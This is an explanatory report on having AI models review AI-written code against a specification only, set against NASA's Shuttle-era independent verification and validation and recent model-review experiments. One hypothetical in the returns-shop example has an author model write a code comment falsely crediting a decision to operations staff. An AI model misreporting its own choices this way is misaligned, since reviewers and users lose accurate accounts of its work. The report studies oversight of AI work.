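# Specification-only review of AI-written work, and its model in independent verification and validation

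## What is specification-only review?

Specification-only review is a way of checking finished work, most often code written by an AI model, in which the reviewer sees only the work and a written statement of what it must do. The reviewer does not see any conversation, reasoning, or record of what the author tried and dropped. The idea comes from independent verification and validation, the practice in aerospace and other safety-critical fields of giving software to a separate organisation to check. With coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code for long stretches with little supervision, a developer can now ask a second model to check the code in this way before any person reads it.

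In this report, the *author* is whoever produced the work, whether a model, an agent or a person, and the *reviewer* is whoever judges it. The *specification* is the written statement of what the work must do, such as a task description, a list of requirements or a contract. The *artifact* is the finished work under review, including its comments and tests. The *development history* is everything that led up to the artifact, including conversation, reasoning, drafts, decisions and the author's use of tools.

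A human reviewer who sat in the project's meetings can't forget what was said, and so can't fully separate the artifact from its history. This separation is much clearer with a language model. A model works inside a session, a conversation whose text serves as its working memory, and as Song (2026) points out in *Cross-Context Review*, a new session holds nothing from earlier ones. Whoever sets up the review therefore decides what the reviewer knows by choosing what goes into its session. An author's notes can still reach the reviewer by accident, because they could easily end up in the file of standing project instructions that, according to Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, Claude Code, the agent reads at the start of every conversation.

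### What each reviewer sees

Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, treats starting a new session and choosing what that session may read as separate decisions. Farrag lists four things a reviewer might receive: the conversation in which the author drafted the work, the document under review, the code it refers to, and an independent statement of the requirements. Of the eight tools whose documentation Farrag read, seven describe a review step. Four of those prescribe a fresh context, but only two name the original requirements as something the reviewer should get. So "a fresh reviewer" can mean several different checks, and it helps to separate them by what the reviewer receives.

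| Who checks | Development history | Specification | Artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-session reviewer | yes | yes | yes |
| Specification-only reviewer | no | yes | yes |
| Artifact-only reviewer | no | no | yes |
| Test writer working from the specification | no | yes | no |

A same-session reviewer is the author model itself, asked to check its work in the same conversation where it did it. The test writer is a reviewer only in a loose sense, because it writes down what the code should do, and the code is judged later, when somebody runs the tests.

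Published terms don't match these rows exactly. Song's Cross-Context Review is artifact-only because a fresh session gets just the artifact and a standard review prompt, not the instructions the author worked from. Song's Subagent Review adds the original prompt, which serves as a specification and makes it close to specification-only review. Anthropic describes a reviewer that "sees only the diff and the criteria you give it", where a diff lists the lines a change adds and removes. This counts as specification-only review if the developer supplies the requirements as the criteria, but running the built-in command that looks for bugs in the diff is closer to artifact-only review.

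### The shop's returns

Suppose a shop wants software to handle returned goods, and its specification has three requirements:

- R1: accept a return requested within 30 days of delivery.
- R2: refund the amount paid.
- R3: record every refused request.

The author model delivers this:

```python
def handle_return(order, today):
    # 30 days from the order date, agreed with operations
    if (today - order.order_date).days > 30:
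        return None
    return order.list_price
```

The code breaks all three requirements. It counts from the order date instead of the delivery date, refunds the list price even to a customer who bought at a discount, and rejects late requests without recording them. Yet it runs without errors, and it gives the right answer for a customer who paid full price, received the parcel on the day of the order and wants to return it a week later.

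A specification-only reviewer can find all three faults by checking the code against each requirement. The code uses `order_date` where R1 refers to delivery, uses `list_price` where R2 refers to the amount paid, and never writes the record that R3 requires. The comment is harder to check. It is part of the artifact, so the reviewer still sees it when the history is hidden, but can't find out whether operations (the staff who run the warehouse and shipping) ever agreed to what it describes.

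An artifact-only reviewer has far less information. Thirty days is a plausible window, the comment gives a reason for the starting date, and no line contradicts another. Someone who knows shops might question refunding the list price, or suggest logging refusals as good practice, but would be guessing what this shop wants. According to BMad Method's *Review a Change*, a documentation page for a toolkit that runs coding agents, reviewers without a statement of intent "can only judge the diff against itself". When there is a specification, the toolkit can mark a finding "decision needed", meaning that a person has to settle an ambiguous choice. Without one, it drops that category and marks every surviving finding as something to patch or to defer. The order date in the shop's code looks like a finding that a person should settle.

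The test writer never sees the comment. Working from R1, it might invent an order placed on 1 March and delivered on 10 March, with a return requested on 5 April. That is 26 days after delivery and 35 after the order, so the shop should accept the return, but the code refuses it. For R2, it might invent a jacket with a list price of €80 that sold for €60, and expect a refund of €60, but the code refunds €80. Engineers call whatever determines the correct result of a test the *test oracle*, and here it comes from the requirements alone. R3 is harder to test because the specification doesn't say where the record should go or what it should contain, so the test writer has to guess or be told.

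The same-session reviewer has all of this material and the conversation as well. The comment would read the same whether or not operations had agreed, and only this reviewer can look up which is true. A manager may have written, halfway through the conversation, that the window should run from the order date because the courier's delivery dates are unreliable. Or there may be no such message, and the author may have found no delivery date in the order records, used the order date instead, and falsely attributed the choice to operations.

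### Verification and validation

Checking the code against R1 to R3 is *verification*. Asking whether a 30-day window, or the program as a whole, serves the shop and its customers is *validation*. In NASA's systems engineering handbook, the question for verification is "Was the end product realized right?" and the question for validation is "Was the right end product realized?" The two processes can look similar, as the handbook notes, but they have different objectives. Standard 1012 from IEEE, the engineers' association, covers both.

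NASA's list of inputs to verification is fairly close to what a specification-only reviewer gets. It includes the product with its supporting documentation, an agreed set of requirements with acceptance criteria for each, a plan, and any test equipment, but not the designers' conversations. NASA adds that verifiers may also need the mission's goals and the concept of operations (an account of how people will use the system) for context. The handbook notes that the developer often performs product verification, and moving the job to a separate organisation is a further step.

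Validation also checks the specification itself. NASA's software engineering handbook has project managers check that the requirements reflect what the customer intended, and gives the Mars Polar Lander as an example. The mission failed in part because the software requirements did not cover vibrations during landing that could shut the engine off too early. A reviewer checking the code against that specification would have found no requirement about these vibrations. A specification-only reviewer may remark that something seems to be missing, and a good one probably will, but it has no separate evidence of what the user needs.

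The same document can also change roles during a project. The US Department of Energy's glossary entry *Verification* quotes the 2004 edition of the IEEE standard, under which verification means checking whether the products of a development phase satisfy the conditions set at the start of that phase. A design is an artifact while somebody checks it against the requirements, and it becomes the specification once somebody writes code from it. This matters for reading the research because Farrag's artifacts are design documents, while Song's are code, tutorials and presentation scripts.

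### Counting a reviewer's mistakes

A reviewer makes a *false acceptance* when it passes wrong work and a *false rejection* when it fails correct work. For example, if a reviewer judges four wrong programs and six correct ones, and fails three of the wrong ones and two of the correct ones, it has made one false acceptance and two false rejections.

*Precision* is the share of the programs it failed that deserved to fail, here 3 out of 5, or 60%. *Recall* is the share of the wrong programs that it caught, 3 out of 4, or 75%. *F1* combines the two as a harmonic mean, an average that leans towards the lower figure:

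F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 ≈ 67%

F1 gives no credit for passing correct programs, so it can make a bad reviewer look better than it is. A reviewer that fails all ten programs without reading them has a recall of 100%, a precision of 40% and an F1 of 57%, not far behind the reviewer above. Readers should be a little suspicious of a results table that includes F1 but leaves out false rejections.

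Many experiments score individual findings instead of verdicts on whole programs. Researchers plant known errors, called *seeded defects*, and check which ones the review mentions. In Song's scoring, a finding that matches a planted error is a true positive, any other finding is a false positive, and a planted error that no finding matches is a false negative. Researchers can then calculate precision, recall and F1 as before, but not a false rejection rate, because nobody can count the places where a reviewer correctly reported nothing. Some false positives may also be real faults that nobody planted, a possibility Farrag raises.

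A reviewer's instructions can push it towards reporting false problems or missing real ones. Anthropic warns that a model asked to look for gaps tends to come back with a few even if the code is fine, and advises telling it to flag only what affects correctness or the stated requirements. BMad Method's *Adversarial Review*, by contrast, halts if a review has no findings and requires the reviewer to analyse the work again or explain why it found nothing. This rule presumably prevents some lazy approvals, but it also pressures the reviewer to find fault with a good program.

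### Excuses and facts

People who favour hiding the history expect the reviewer to judge the work without the author's excuses. Song says a creator "knows too much", including the intent behind an ambiguous line, the reasoning behind an odd claim, and the circumstances that make a gap seem acceptable. In the shop's case, the history might contain a long, sensible discussion of missing delivery dates that makes the order date look like a decent compromise. A reader who has only R1 would see that the date is wrong. Anthropic recommends a fresh context so that the model won't favour code it has just written. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, says review works best when the coding and reviewing agents share no context beforehand.

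Another reason to hide the history is its length. Song puts a typical working session at more than 50,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text), compared with about 5,000 for the artifact and the review prompt, and Anthropic says performance drops as a session fills up. A one-page summary of the author's decisions should do little harm if length is the only problem, but it would still give the reviewer the author's excuses in concentrated form.

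BMad Method's two pages appear to disagree because they use "intent" in two senses. One tells the reviewer to judge "the artifact, not the intent", meaning what the author had in mind when it wrote `order_date`. The other asks the user to supply the intent, meaning what the shop asked for. Specification-only review keeps the shop's request and discards the author's intent.

However, hiding the conversation history may also hide facts that the reviewer needs. In Farrag's example, a developer asks for pending chat commands to expire after 60 seconds, but the design document specifies five minutes. A reviewer who has only the design can explain exactly when a command expires and still approve the wrong time, however careful they are, because the 60-second figure appears only in the conversation. A specification that recorded the figure would have let the reviewer catch the error without seeing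 the conversation, so how much a reviewer loses depends heavily on how faithfully the specification records the decisions.

In the shop's case, the right response to the R1 finding depends on whether the message from operations exists. If it does, the code still departs from R1 as written, but R1 is what needs correcting, and a reviewer who has the date changed back to delivery reverses a real decision. If it doesn't, the code is wrong, and a reviewer who trusts the comment misses the fault. For R2 and R3, the code has no comment to justify the list price or the missing record, and the specification is enough to find both faults.

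## What does independence mean in safety-critical software?

An independent checker of safety-critical software is separate from the developer in who does the checking (technical independence), who directs it (managerial independence) and who pays for it (financial independence). IEEE (2005) defines these three kinds in an annex to the 2004 edition of Standard 1012, which has since been revised, most recently as IEEE (2025). A committee that advised NASA on the Space Shuttle had already used nearly the same definitions in 1993.

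*Technical independence* means that the checkers took no part in developing the software and form their own understanding of the problem and of how the system is supposed to solve it. IEEE calls this a "fresh viewpoint" and values it for finding subtle errors that people close to the solution overlook. Technical independence also covers tools, because a fault in a shared test tool can hide a fault in the software. The checkers may share expensive tools such as a simulator or a compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions), but they should normally test them first.

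*Managerial independence* means the checkers belong to an organisation outside both the development group and the programme's management. They decide which parts of the software to examine, how and when, and which problems to pursue. They report to the developer and the programme's managers at the same time, so the developer can't withhold or soften a finding.

*Financial independence* means somebody outside the development organisation controls the checkers' budget. Without it, a developer who is running late can spend money meant for checking on finishing the work.

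Suppose the shop with the returns software hired one firm to write it and another to check it. An engineer at the checking firm has technical independence if she reads R1 and works out for herself that the 30 days start at delivery. She has no managerial independence if the developer can tell her to leave refunds alone and check the error messages instead. If the developer also pays her out of its own fee, she has no financial independence, because the developer can settle any argument by ending her contract.

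### Weaker arrangements

Many projects have these kinds of independence only in part. The IEEE annex grades five common arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who checks | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A separate organisation that reports to the main contractor | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
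| Integrated | A separate organisation working side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Internal | Other staff of the developer | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | Staff of the developer who attend the same reviews as the development team | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

Regulations and standards generally require the classical arrangement where a failure could kill people or end a mission. Projects choose the other arrangements because separation has drawbacks. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) reported that, in the US Air Force's experience, findings took longer to reach the developers the further the checkers were from the daily work. Internal checkers already know the system, which saves months of learning, but they may share the assumption that hid an error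 from their colleagues.

Even in the embedded arrangement, the checkers should be different people from the developers. Same-session review doesn't meet that condition.

### How the Shuttle got its independent checkers

The Space Shuttle flew almost entirely under computer control. Four of its five main computers ran the same primary software and the fifth ran a backup. Some events had to happen within milliseconds of the right time, and every flight required changes to thousands of lines of code. These details come from the General Accounting Office (GAO 1991), which audited the US government for Congress.

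Several inquiries into the loss of Challenger and its crew in January 1986 examined software, though it had not caused the accident. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission, wrote an appendix to its report in which he opposed suggestions from NASA managers that elaborate software tests were no longer necessary. He argued that even a small change to one part of a program can cause errors in another.

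The commission also asked for an outside audit of NASA's risk assessment. The National Research Council, an advisory body of the US national academies, carried it out. Its panel reported in January 1988 that IBM both wrote and verified the primary flight software. A separate IBM group did the verification under the same contract, and GAO found that this group and the developers reported to the same manager. The panel thought the work was well run and the teamwork good, but that so much collaboration left too few checks and balances.

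In March 1988 a committee of the House of Representatives urged NASA to set up independent checking. NASA believed its procedures were already sound, but in May it expanded an existing contract with Intermetrics to include it. NASA also formed a 16-person steering group to recommend improvements. The group met once, agreed that more oversight would help, and lost momentum when its chairman moved to the space station programme.

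By February 1991, when GAO reported, the Shuttle programme office planned to stop paying Intermetrics to check the software. Officials said the problems Intermetrics found were either insignificant or ones NASA's own processes would have caught, and that the money could do more good elsewhere. GAO argued, mostly on principle, that someone outside the programme should check software if an undetected error could kill people. NASA's own guidebook said an independent checker should have "no stake in the success or failure of the software."

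NASA then asked the National Research Council for another opinion. In *Independent Verification and Validation for Space Shuttle Flight Software* (1992), a council committee chaired by the computer scientist Nancy Leveson advised NASA to keep the independent checkers. Leveson had earlier shown with John Knight that separately written programs fail together more often than chance would predict. By the time of the committee's final report in 1993, NASA had decided to make the checkers a permanent part of the programme.

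NASA's independent verification and validation facility opened in Fairmont, West Virginia, in 1994, according to *Bill Jackson*, a NASA Tech Briefs interview with its deputy director. The facility reports to the Goddard Space Flight Center and checks software for projects across the agency.

### An error the budget left in place

The clearest case for managerial and financial independence arose in May 1992, while the committee was at work. The crew of the Shuttle Endeavour was trying to meet and repair the Intelsat satellite. The Lambert routine, which calculated the engine firings, failed to settle on an answer because it held the Shuttle's position and velocity in double precision but the limits on the calculation in single precision, which keeps fewer digits. NASA nearly abandoned the rescue before ground controllers sent up a value that worked.

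IBM's code gave those variables the precision stated in the requirements, so, according to a senior IBM engineer, the software passed every test before the flight. A specification-only reviewer would probably have passed it too. As with the Mars Polar Lander, the fault was in the specification, but here the requirement was wrong rather than missing.

Intermetrics had come close to finding the error before the flight. After an earlier problem with arithmetic precision, the board that controlled changes to the Shuttle's software asked the contractors to look for similar cases. Intermetrics built a tool and found more than 3,400 places in the primary software that mixed the two precisions. To save money, the programme then limited detailed investigation to functions it considered safety-critical. The Lambert routine wasn't on that list, so nobody investigated its loss of precision in detail.

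The National Research Council thought that Intermetrics "may well have discovered" the error if it had been free to continue. Nobody can verify that, and Intermetrics did the search under a separate systems engineering task, not as part of its independent checking. The case still illustrates the problem well, because Intermetrics had the skill, the tool and a list of suspicious places, but the programme office decided how far it could look.

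The case also shows how loosely the grades in the IEEE table can fit a real project. The committee classed the Shuttle's arrangement as modified, a class that IEEE would later give its highest rating for financial independence because the checkers have a separate budget. The National Research Council, however, judged that the Shuttle's checkers had good technical independence but little managerial or financial independence. They had their own contract, but it came from the programme office, which had been trying to end it.

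Their technical independence was also imperfect. GAO described Intermetrics as a contractor not involved in Shuttle software, but the company supplied the compiler for it. Five of the problems that Intermetrics reported concerned illegal use of certain address bits, and the remedy included changing that compiler.

### What independent checkers read

It is easy to imagine that independent checkers receive the requirements and the finished product, and nothing in between. NASA's checkers see much more. NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023), the procedure for its analysts, covers material from every stage of a project:

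- concept documents, which describe the proposed solution
- system and software requirements
- test plans, cases and procedures
- the architecture and detailed design
- source code and test results
- operating procedures, user manuals and training documents

The analysts follow each requirement forward into the design and the code. They also work backward, looking for anything in the code that nobody required. The recorded links that make both checks possible are called *traceability*. In the shop's software, the forward check would show that no code implements R3, the requirement to record refusals. The backward check would reveal the order date, which no requirement mentions.

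NASA's analysts also get some of the development history, including the feasibility studies behind important decisions and the derivation of complex algorithms. Their plan for each project should consider access to the developer's document stores and its issue and risk trackers. They attend the project's design reviews, and their managers encourage technical exchange with the developer. An analyst working this way at the shop could ask whether operations really agreed to the order date, and would have a fair chance of finding out.

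The analysts are independent in how they reach their conclusions. They write and maintain their own account of the system, its goals and its operating conditions, and judge the developer's documents against that account. They rank parts of the system by the likelihood and impact of a failure, and use the ranking to decide where to concentrate.

They also ask throughout whether the software will do what it should, whether it will avoid doing what it shouldn't, and whether it will respond properly under adverse conditions. The shop's three requirements mostly help answer the first question. They don't specify, for instance, what should happen when the courier records no delivery date.

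Analysts may not use all of this material even when they have it. NASA added an objective to the framework in 2021 after its analysts had concentrated on requirements that the developer would verify by testing and neglected those that it would verify by analysis, demonstration or inspection.

### Where the developer's account counts against independence

IEEE treats the developer's own account as a threat to independence in one place, the 2004 annex on reused software. Checkers of old software often lack the documents they need, so the annex lists substitutes with their advantages and drawbacks. One is to run the software on test inputs and compare the results with requirements derived from the user's manual, which the annex calls "independent analysis". Reading the developer's notebook can give insight into the design and into problems during early development, but the annex lists as a drawback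 that this is "not a totally independent analysis". It lists the same drawback for interviews with the original developers.

So IEEE's engineers saw the same trade-off as advocates of specification-only review. They accepted the loss of independence in return for the information, and advised combining several methods so that each could make up for another's weaknesses. IEEE also ranks these substitutes, and places reading the developer's test results and notebook in the group to try first.

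Other safety standards also regulate who does the checking more than what the checker may read. DO-178C, the main standard for software on civil aircraft, requires someone other than an item's developer to verify it for certain objectives, and there are more of these objectives when a failure would be more dangerous. The verifier can be a colleague from the same company. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, lets an independent person do the assessment when the stakes are lower but requires an independent organisation when they are highest. Both standards let the checker read the design and the code.

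Specification-only review therefore has a stricter rule about information than human independent verification and validation does, but its rules about management and money are usually weaker. An author agent that starts its own reviewer, chooses which files to show it and decides which findings to act on has a great deal of control over the review, even if the reviewer never sees the conversation. To address this, an agent team needs some equivalent of a reporting line and a protected budget.

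The difference makes some sense, because human reviewers and language models have different weaknesses. A person has to learn a lot about a large system before they can check it well. IBM estimated that new employees took at least two years to understand the Shuttle's flight software. People with that much knowledge can't avoid hearing the developers' reasons, so NASA relies on separate employers and separate orders to keep their judgement independent. A language model can read the whole artifact in minutes, which makes it easy to withhold the developer's account altogether.

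The developer's account may not do human checkers as much harm as the standards suggest. The 1992 committee worried that peer pressure could silence individual engineers, and that the first proposed solution to a problem could bias everyone's later thinking, but it reported finding no instance of either on the Shuttle. In 1993 the committee said that the greatest value of verification and validation came from the interaction between checkers and developers. Specification-only review has no such interaction, at least until the reviewer has delivered its findings.

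### What the Shuttle's checkers found

Two counts of Intermetrics' results exist, and they leave very different impressions. GAO looked at 219 recommendations that the company had made:

| What NASA did with the recommendation | Number |
|---|---|
| Changed the software | 6 |
| Had not yet analysed or reviewed it | 51 |
| Deferred it as a minor matter of documentation or maintenance | 29 |
| Ruled it invalid, or ruled that it needed no software change | 133 |

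On these figures, fewer than 3% of the recommendations had led to a change. The table doesn't give a rate of false alarms, because its last row combines recommendations that were wrong with correct ones that didn't require a change to the software. An Intermetrics director told GAO that the company had agreed with NASA's handling in every case so far, which makes it less likely that NASA was dismissing good advice. But a contractor that depends on the programme office for its funding has a reason not to disagree with it.

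The National Research Council counted 37 discrepancy reports, NASA's formal reports of software errors, that Intermetrics and its subcontractor had written or prompted by July 1992. Twelve concerned Severity 1 errors, which could have destroyed a Shuttle or killed its crew. Three more were equally dangerous but could arise only if, for example, the crew broke established procedures or several systems failed at once. The committee said that the checkers had found several Severity 1 errors that the ordinary process had missed. By then the programme office also acknowledged that the checking had been valuable and effective, which is not what its officials had told GAO.

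Four of the Severity 1 reports concerned how the primary software, written by IBM, interacted with the backup software, written by Rockwell. One described a way for all the main engines to shut down. The other three involved errors that could have killed the crew if they had needed the backup while aborting a launch. Each developer concentrated on its own program. The checkers found these errors because they had orders to look at both programs, not because they were ignorant of how the developers had worked. A reviewer given only IBM's code and requirements could hardly have found them, even in a fresh session.

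There are good reasons to be cautious about the count of Severity 1 errors. NASA graded severity by the worst possible consequence, however unlikely. There was no comparison programme without independent checkers, and NASA had asked the committee not to evaluate Intermetrics' performance. IBM's internal checking was also very good. By the company's own measures, it found about 80% of errors before each new version was built and 98% before its first release. Eight Severity 1 errors remained in code that flew, but none of them showed up in flight.

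For a crewed spacecraft, though, even a few missed errors can be very serious. In 1992 the independent checking cost $3.2 million a year, about 3% of what NASA spent on developing and checking the flight software. Endeavour, built to replace Challenger, had cost about $2 billion. Counting only the cost of a replacement, the checkers would pay for themselves if they reduced the yearly chance of losing a Shuttle by 0.16 percentage points. The committee couldn't show that the reduction was that large, because it thought nobody could accurately estimate the risk of a software accident. It still considered the cost clearly justified, which seems reasonable with lives at stake.

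The same calculation gives a different answer for ordinary software. If the returns program refunds €20 too much now and then, the shop can afford only a very cheap reviewer.

### Comparisons with and without independent checkers

Few researchers have compared projects that had independent checkers with similar ones that didn't. In an early attempt, NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory used independent checkers on two medium-sized projects in flight dynamics, the field concerned with a spacecraft's path and orientation. Page, McGarry and Card, in *A practical experience with independent verification and validation*, compared these projects with two similar past ones on measures such as productivity, reliability and ease of maintenance. They found that the independent checking helped neither the process nor the product.

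Four projects are too few to settle much, and the older ones also differed from the newer ones in ways unrelated to checking. In *Methodology Evaluation*, an earlier talk on the laboratory's work, Page limited the subject to "one class of application". The result may well hold for medium-sized projects with experienced developers, where an extra organisation adds meetings and paperwork to work that was already going well. It is weaker evidence about a project like the Shuttle, with several contractors and a gap between their programs.

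A later study, paid for by NASA's Langley Research Center, found clear benefits from independent checking. *Adding Value to the Software Development Process* (1998), a report from Virginia Tech, says the study was meant to confirm or refute the usual claims for such checking. Two groups built a software system from the same requirements, and only one had an independent team. According to an earlier Virginia Tech report, *Reducing the Mean Time to Remove Faults Through Early Fault Detection* (1996), the researchers recorded the faults that each group found and removed in every phase.

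James Arthur published the results with Gröner, Hayhurst and Holloway (1999). According to the summary in Arthur and Nance's *Verification and Validation Without Independence* (2000), the group with independent checkers detected errors a full phase earlier, spent half as much effort removing them, and produced much better documentation. Its development process also varied less, by a statistically significant amount.

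The study's main weakness is that it had only one group in each condition. A statistical test can show that the two groups performed differently, but not whether the difference came from the independent checkers or from the people in each group. Arthur and Nance report that both groups did some verification and validation, so the study is closer to a test of independence than it would be if one group had done no checking. But if the independent team also put in extra hours, more checking of any kind might have produced some of the same benefit.

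Arthur and Nance also report an estimate that independent checking adds 10 to 18% to the cost of development. They cite a 1981 study by Radatz, which estimated that a project recovers 20 to 28% of the cost of the checking if the checkers start when coding begins, and 92 to 180% if they start with the requirements. On a $10 million project with $1 million of checking, the savings would be $200,000 to $280,000 for the later start and $920,000 to $1.8 million for the earlier one.

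These figures deserve some suspicion. Arthur and Nance took the savings from a 1989 guide by Wallace and Fujii, so they are quoting Radatz at second hand. Wallace and Fujii later led the working group for the 2004 IEEE standard, and Fujii sat on the 1992 committee that advised NASA to keep its checkers. Arthur and Nance's own paper is subtitled "A Recipe for Failure". The numbers may still be right, but much of the favourable evidence comes from a fairly small circle of people who already believed in the practice. The unfavourable study may also reflect an interest, since Page worked for Computer Sciences Corporation, a contractor that developed software for NASA.

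If Radatz's figures are even roughly right, most of the savings come from catching faults in the requirements before anyone writes code from them. Specification-only review misses those savings because it starts after the code is finished and takes the requirements as given. This may matter less when the author is a model that can rewrite a function in minutes, since a late correction costs far less than it did in 1981, but someone still has to notice the fault.

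## Does hiding the development history help a model find defects?

Nobody has yet shown that a model finds more defects in a first review when it can't see the development history. The most direct test is the experiment in Song's Cross-Context Review, whose first version reported clear gains from a fresh session. Song has since withdrawn most of those claims.

### Song's experiment

Song had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. The model then inserted five errors into each, 150 in all. For instance, it changed a condition in a function that counts business days so that the function included Saturdays. In a script about MCP, a protocol that connects models to tools, it credited OpenAI with something Anthropic had created.

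Claude Opus 4.6 also reviewed the artifacts, under four conditions. Two used a fresh session, one with only the artifact and the other with the artifact and the author's original request. The other two were same-session reviews, one a single pass and the other a second pass with the first review still visible. Song ran each condition three times on each artifact, for a total of 360 reviews, and used a program to match the findings to the planted errors.

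| Review | Sees request | Sees history | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact-only, fresh session | no | no | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one pass | yes | yes | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the request | yes | no | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second pass | yes | yes | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

(F1 is an average over single reviews, so it differs slightly from the value calculated from the other two columns.) All four conditions did poorly. Even the better reviewers found, on average, only about 1.4 of the five errors in each artifact.

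The fresh session with the request, the closest of the four to specification-only review, came third and had the lowest recall, slightly below that of the second same-session pass. Anyone who cites this experiment in favour of specification-only review is relying on the result for artifact-only review.

### The correction

The first version of the paper tested only the first run for statistical significance, and claimed that the ranking was the same in all three. It wasn't, as the F1 scores for each run show:

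| Review | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact-only, fresh session | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% |
| Same session, one pass | 25.7% | 28.6% | excluded (19.4%) |
| Fresh session with the request | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% |
| Same session, second pass | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% |

Song noticed the problem while reusing the records for a later paper, and also found a more serious one in the third same-session run. In that run, 92% of the descriptions of findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song couldn't confirm that the descriptions were the model's unedited output, so he excluded the run. It had the lowest score of the same-session runs, so excluding it raised their average from 24.5% to 27.1%.

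Song then averaged each artifact's scores over the remaining runs and corrected for making three comparisons. The artifact-only reviewer still beat the second same-session pass (p = 0.004, meaning that a gap this large would be very unlikely if the two were equal). Its leads over the fresh session with the request (p = 0.057) and over a single same-session review (p = 0.26) were no longer significant. Including the doubtful run makes both leads significant at p = 0.043, but Song was right to drop it because the results should not depend so heavily on one run.

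The remaining result is that a second review in a fresh session found more errors than a second review in the same session. The wording of the prompt may explain part of this gap. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) includes the prompt specified for the second pass, which told the model to focus especially on parts it had not pointed out before. The second pass produced about as many findings per artifact as a single review (5.5 against 5.6), which suggests that the score doesn't combine findings from both passes. If so, a model that followed the instruction would lose credit for errors it had already found.

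Two papers give other reasons to expect little from a second pass, though. In *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026), most rechecks that models made while reasoning confirmed an earlier step, and few led to a correction. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models that repeatedly checked and corrected their own answers changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

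Language also complicates the result, because the artifacts were in Korean but many of the artifact-only reviews were in English. Song argued that language couldn't explain the whole result, since the fresh session with the request also reviewed in English and still did badly. According to the follow-up, however, 20 of the 30 artifact-only reviews in the first run were in English, while reviews in the other conditions were mostly in Korean. If that is correct, Song's argument fails for the one run in which artifact-only review ranked first. The matching program compared findings with descriptions in Korean, so it may also have given English reviews too little credit, and the overall direction of the bias is unknown.

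Song also has no raw output from the reviews by Claude, only files into which another model session transcribed them, and no record of the prompts the review sessions actually received. The matching program could credit a finding merely for naming the right line. The two papers define one of the five error types differently: the first describes it as text that a reader could misunderstand, and the second as "recoverability gaps". Song is the only author of both papers, and neither has been peer reviewed. Most of these problems are public only because Song looked for and reported them.

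The first paper itself also went through several rounds of Cross-Context Review. Two fresh sessions found 25 errors in the draft, including invented names in the reference list, but the published version still contained the false claim about the three runs.

### Withholding the request

The follow-up, from October 2026, tested the request separately. Song gave the same 30 artifacts to three models from other developers, once with the original request and once without it. None of these reviewers saw the development history, so the comparison is between specification-only and artifact-only review. The F1 scores were:

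| Reviewer | With request | Without request | Change in points | Change if failed sessions score zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.3% | 32.1% | −0.2 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.8% | 29.0% | +2.2 | +2.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.0% | 27.0% | +3.0 | +0.9 |

Song didn't test whether any of these changes could be due to chance. The largest change also depends heavily on how reviews that crashed or returned unreadable output are counted, because eight of the 14 failures came from Gemini 2.5 Flash working without the request.

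Recall and precision changed more consistently. Without the request, all three reviewers found more of the planted errors (between 1.4 and 4.4 points more) and had slightly lower precision. Song suggests that a reviewer with no requirements to check against has to judge the artifact on its own merits, and so notices problems that a compliance check would skip. That may be right, but the results on code alone are inconsistent. GPT-5.4 scored 37.2% with the request and 29.8% without it, while Claude in the first experiment scored 34.1% with it and 40.7% without. Neither gap is convincing, because there were only ten pieces of code.

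### What planted errors can measure

These experiments probably understate the value of a specification, because a reviewer can recognise most of the planted errors without one. A function that counts Saturdays as business days is wrong whatever the user asked for, and so is a talk that names the wrong company. In the shop's R1, by contrast, counting 30 days from the order date is an error only because the shop asked for 30 days from delivery.

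Suppose a program has ten faults, eight general ones that any competent reader could recognise and two that contradict the specification. Without the specification, a reviewer finds four of the general faults and neither of the other two. With it, the reviewer spends some effort checking requirements, and finds three of the general faults and both of the others. The specification raised the total from four to five, but an experimenter who counted only the general faults would see a fall from four to three and conclude that the specification did harm.

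The scoring makes this worse because it counts only planted defects as correct. A reviewer that has the user's request loses precision if it reports a real but unplanted departure from what the user wanted.

Planted errors also make a poor test of the argument about excuses. According to Song's logs, the model planted the errors in separate sessions, so the author's conversation contained no reasoning behind them. Nothing in it could have persuaded a same-session reviewer to accept the wrong weekend, so the experiment could hardly have produced the harm that advocates of hiding the history worry about most.

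### A study that favours the history

*Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) ran a larger comparison and got the opposite result. Three coding models attempted 113 programming tasks, producing 339 code changes, each with a full record of the model's messages, commands and test results. One of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, then reviewed every change. In one condition it had the change and the surrounding code, and in another it also had the development history.

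To score the reviews, Luo, Gao and colleagues had a model compare each piece of code with a reference solution and list the problems a good reviewer should find, 882 in total. When they tried a similar procedure on 100 changes that people had already reviewed, it recovered about 81% of the human reviewers' comments.

With the full history, average recall rose from 23.0% to 25.9%. Recall rose in four of the six combinations of coding model and review tool. It fell by 1.1 and 0.5 points in the other two, both of which had GPT-5.6 Sol reviewing its own code. These drops amount to two comments and one comment out of 185, so they are weak evidence of a bias towards its own work.

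The reviewers had opened only about a tenth of the history they were given, so Luo, Gao and colleagues tried four other ways of using it. All four did better than handing over the whole history. Keeping only the messages between user and author, without the commands and their output, gave a recall of 29.0%. Turning the history into a list of questions to check against the code gave 30.4%, at two to five times the cost of a review without the history. On the 51 problems that explained why a program had failed its task, the list of questions raised recall from 22.9% to 40.4%.

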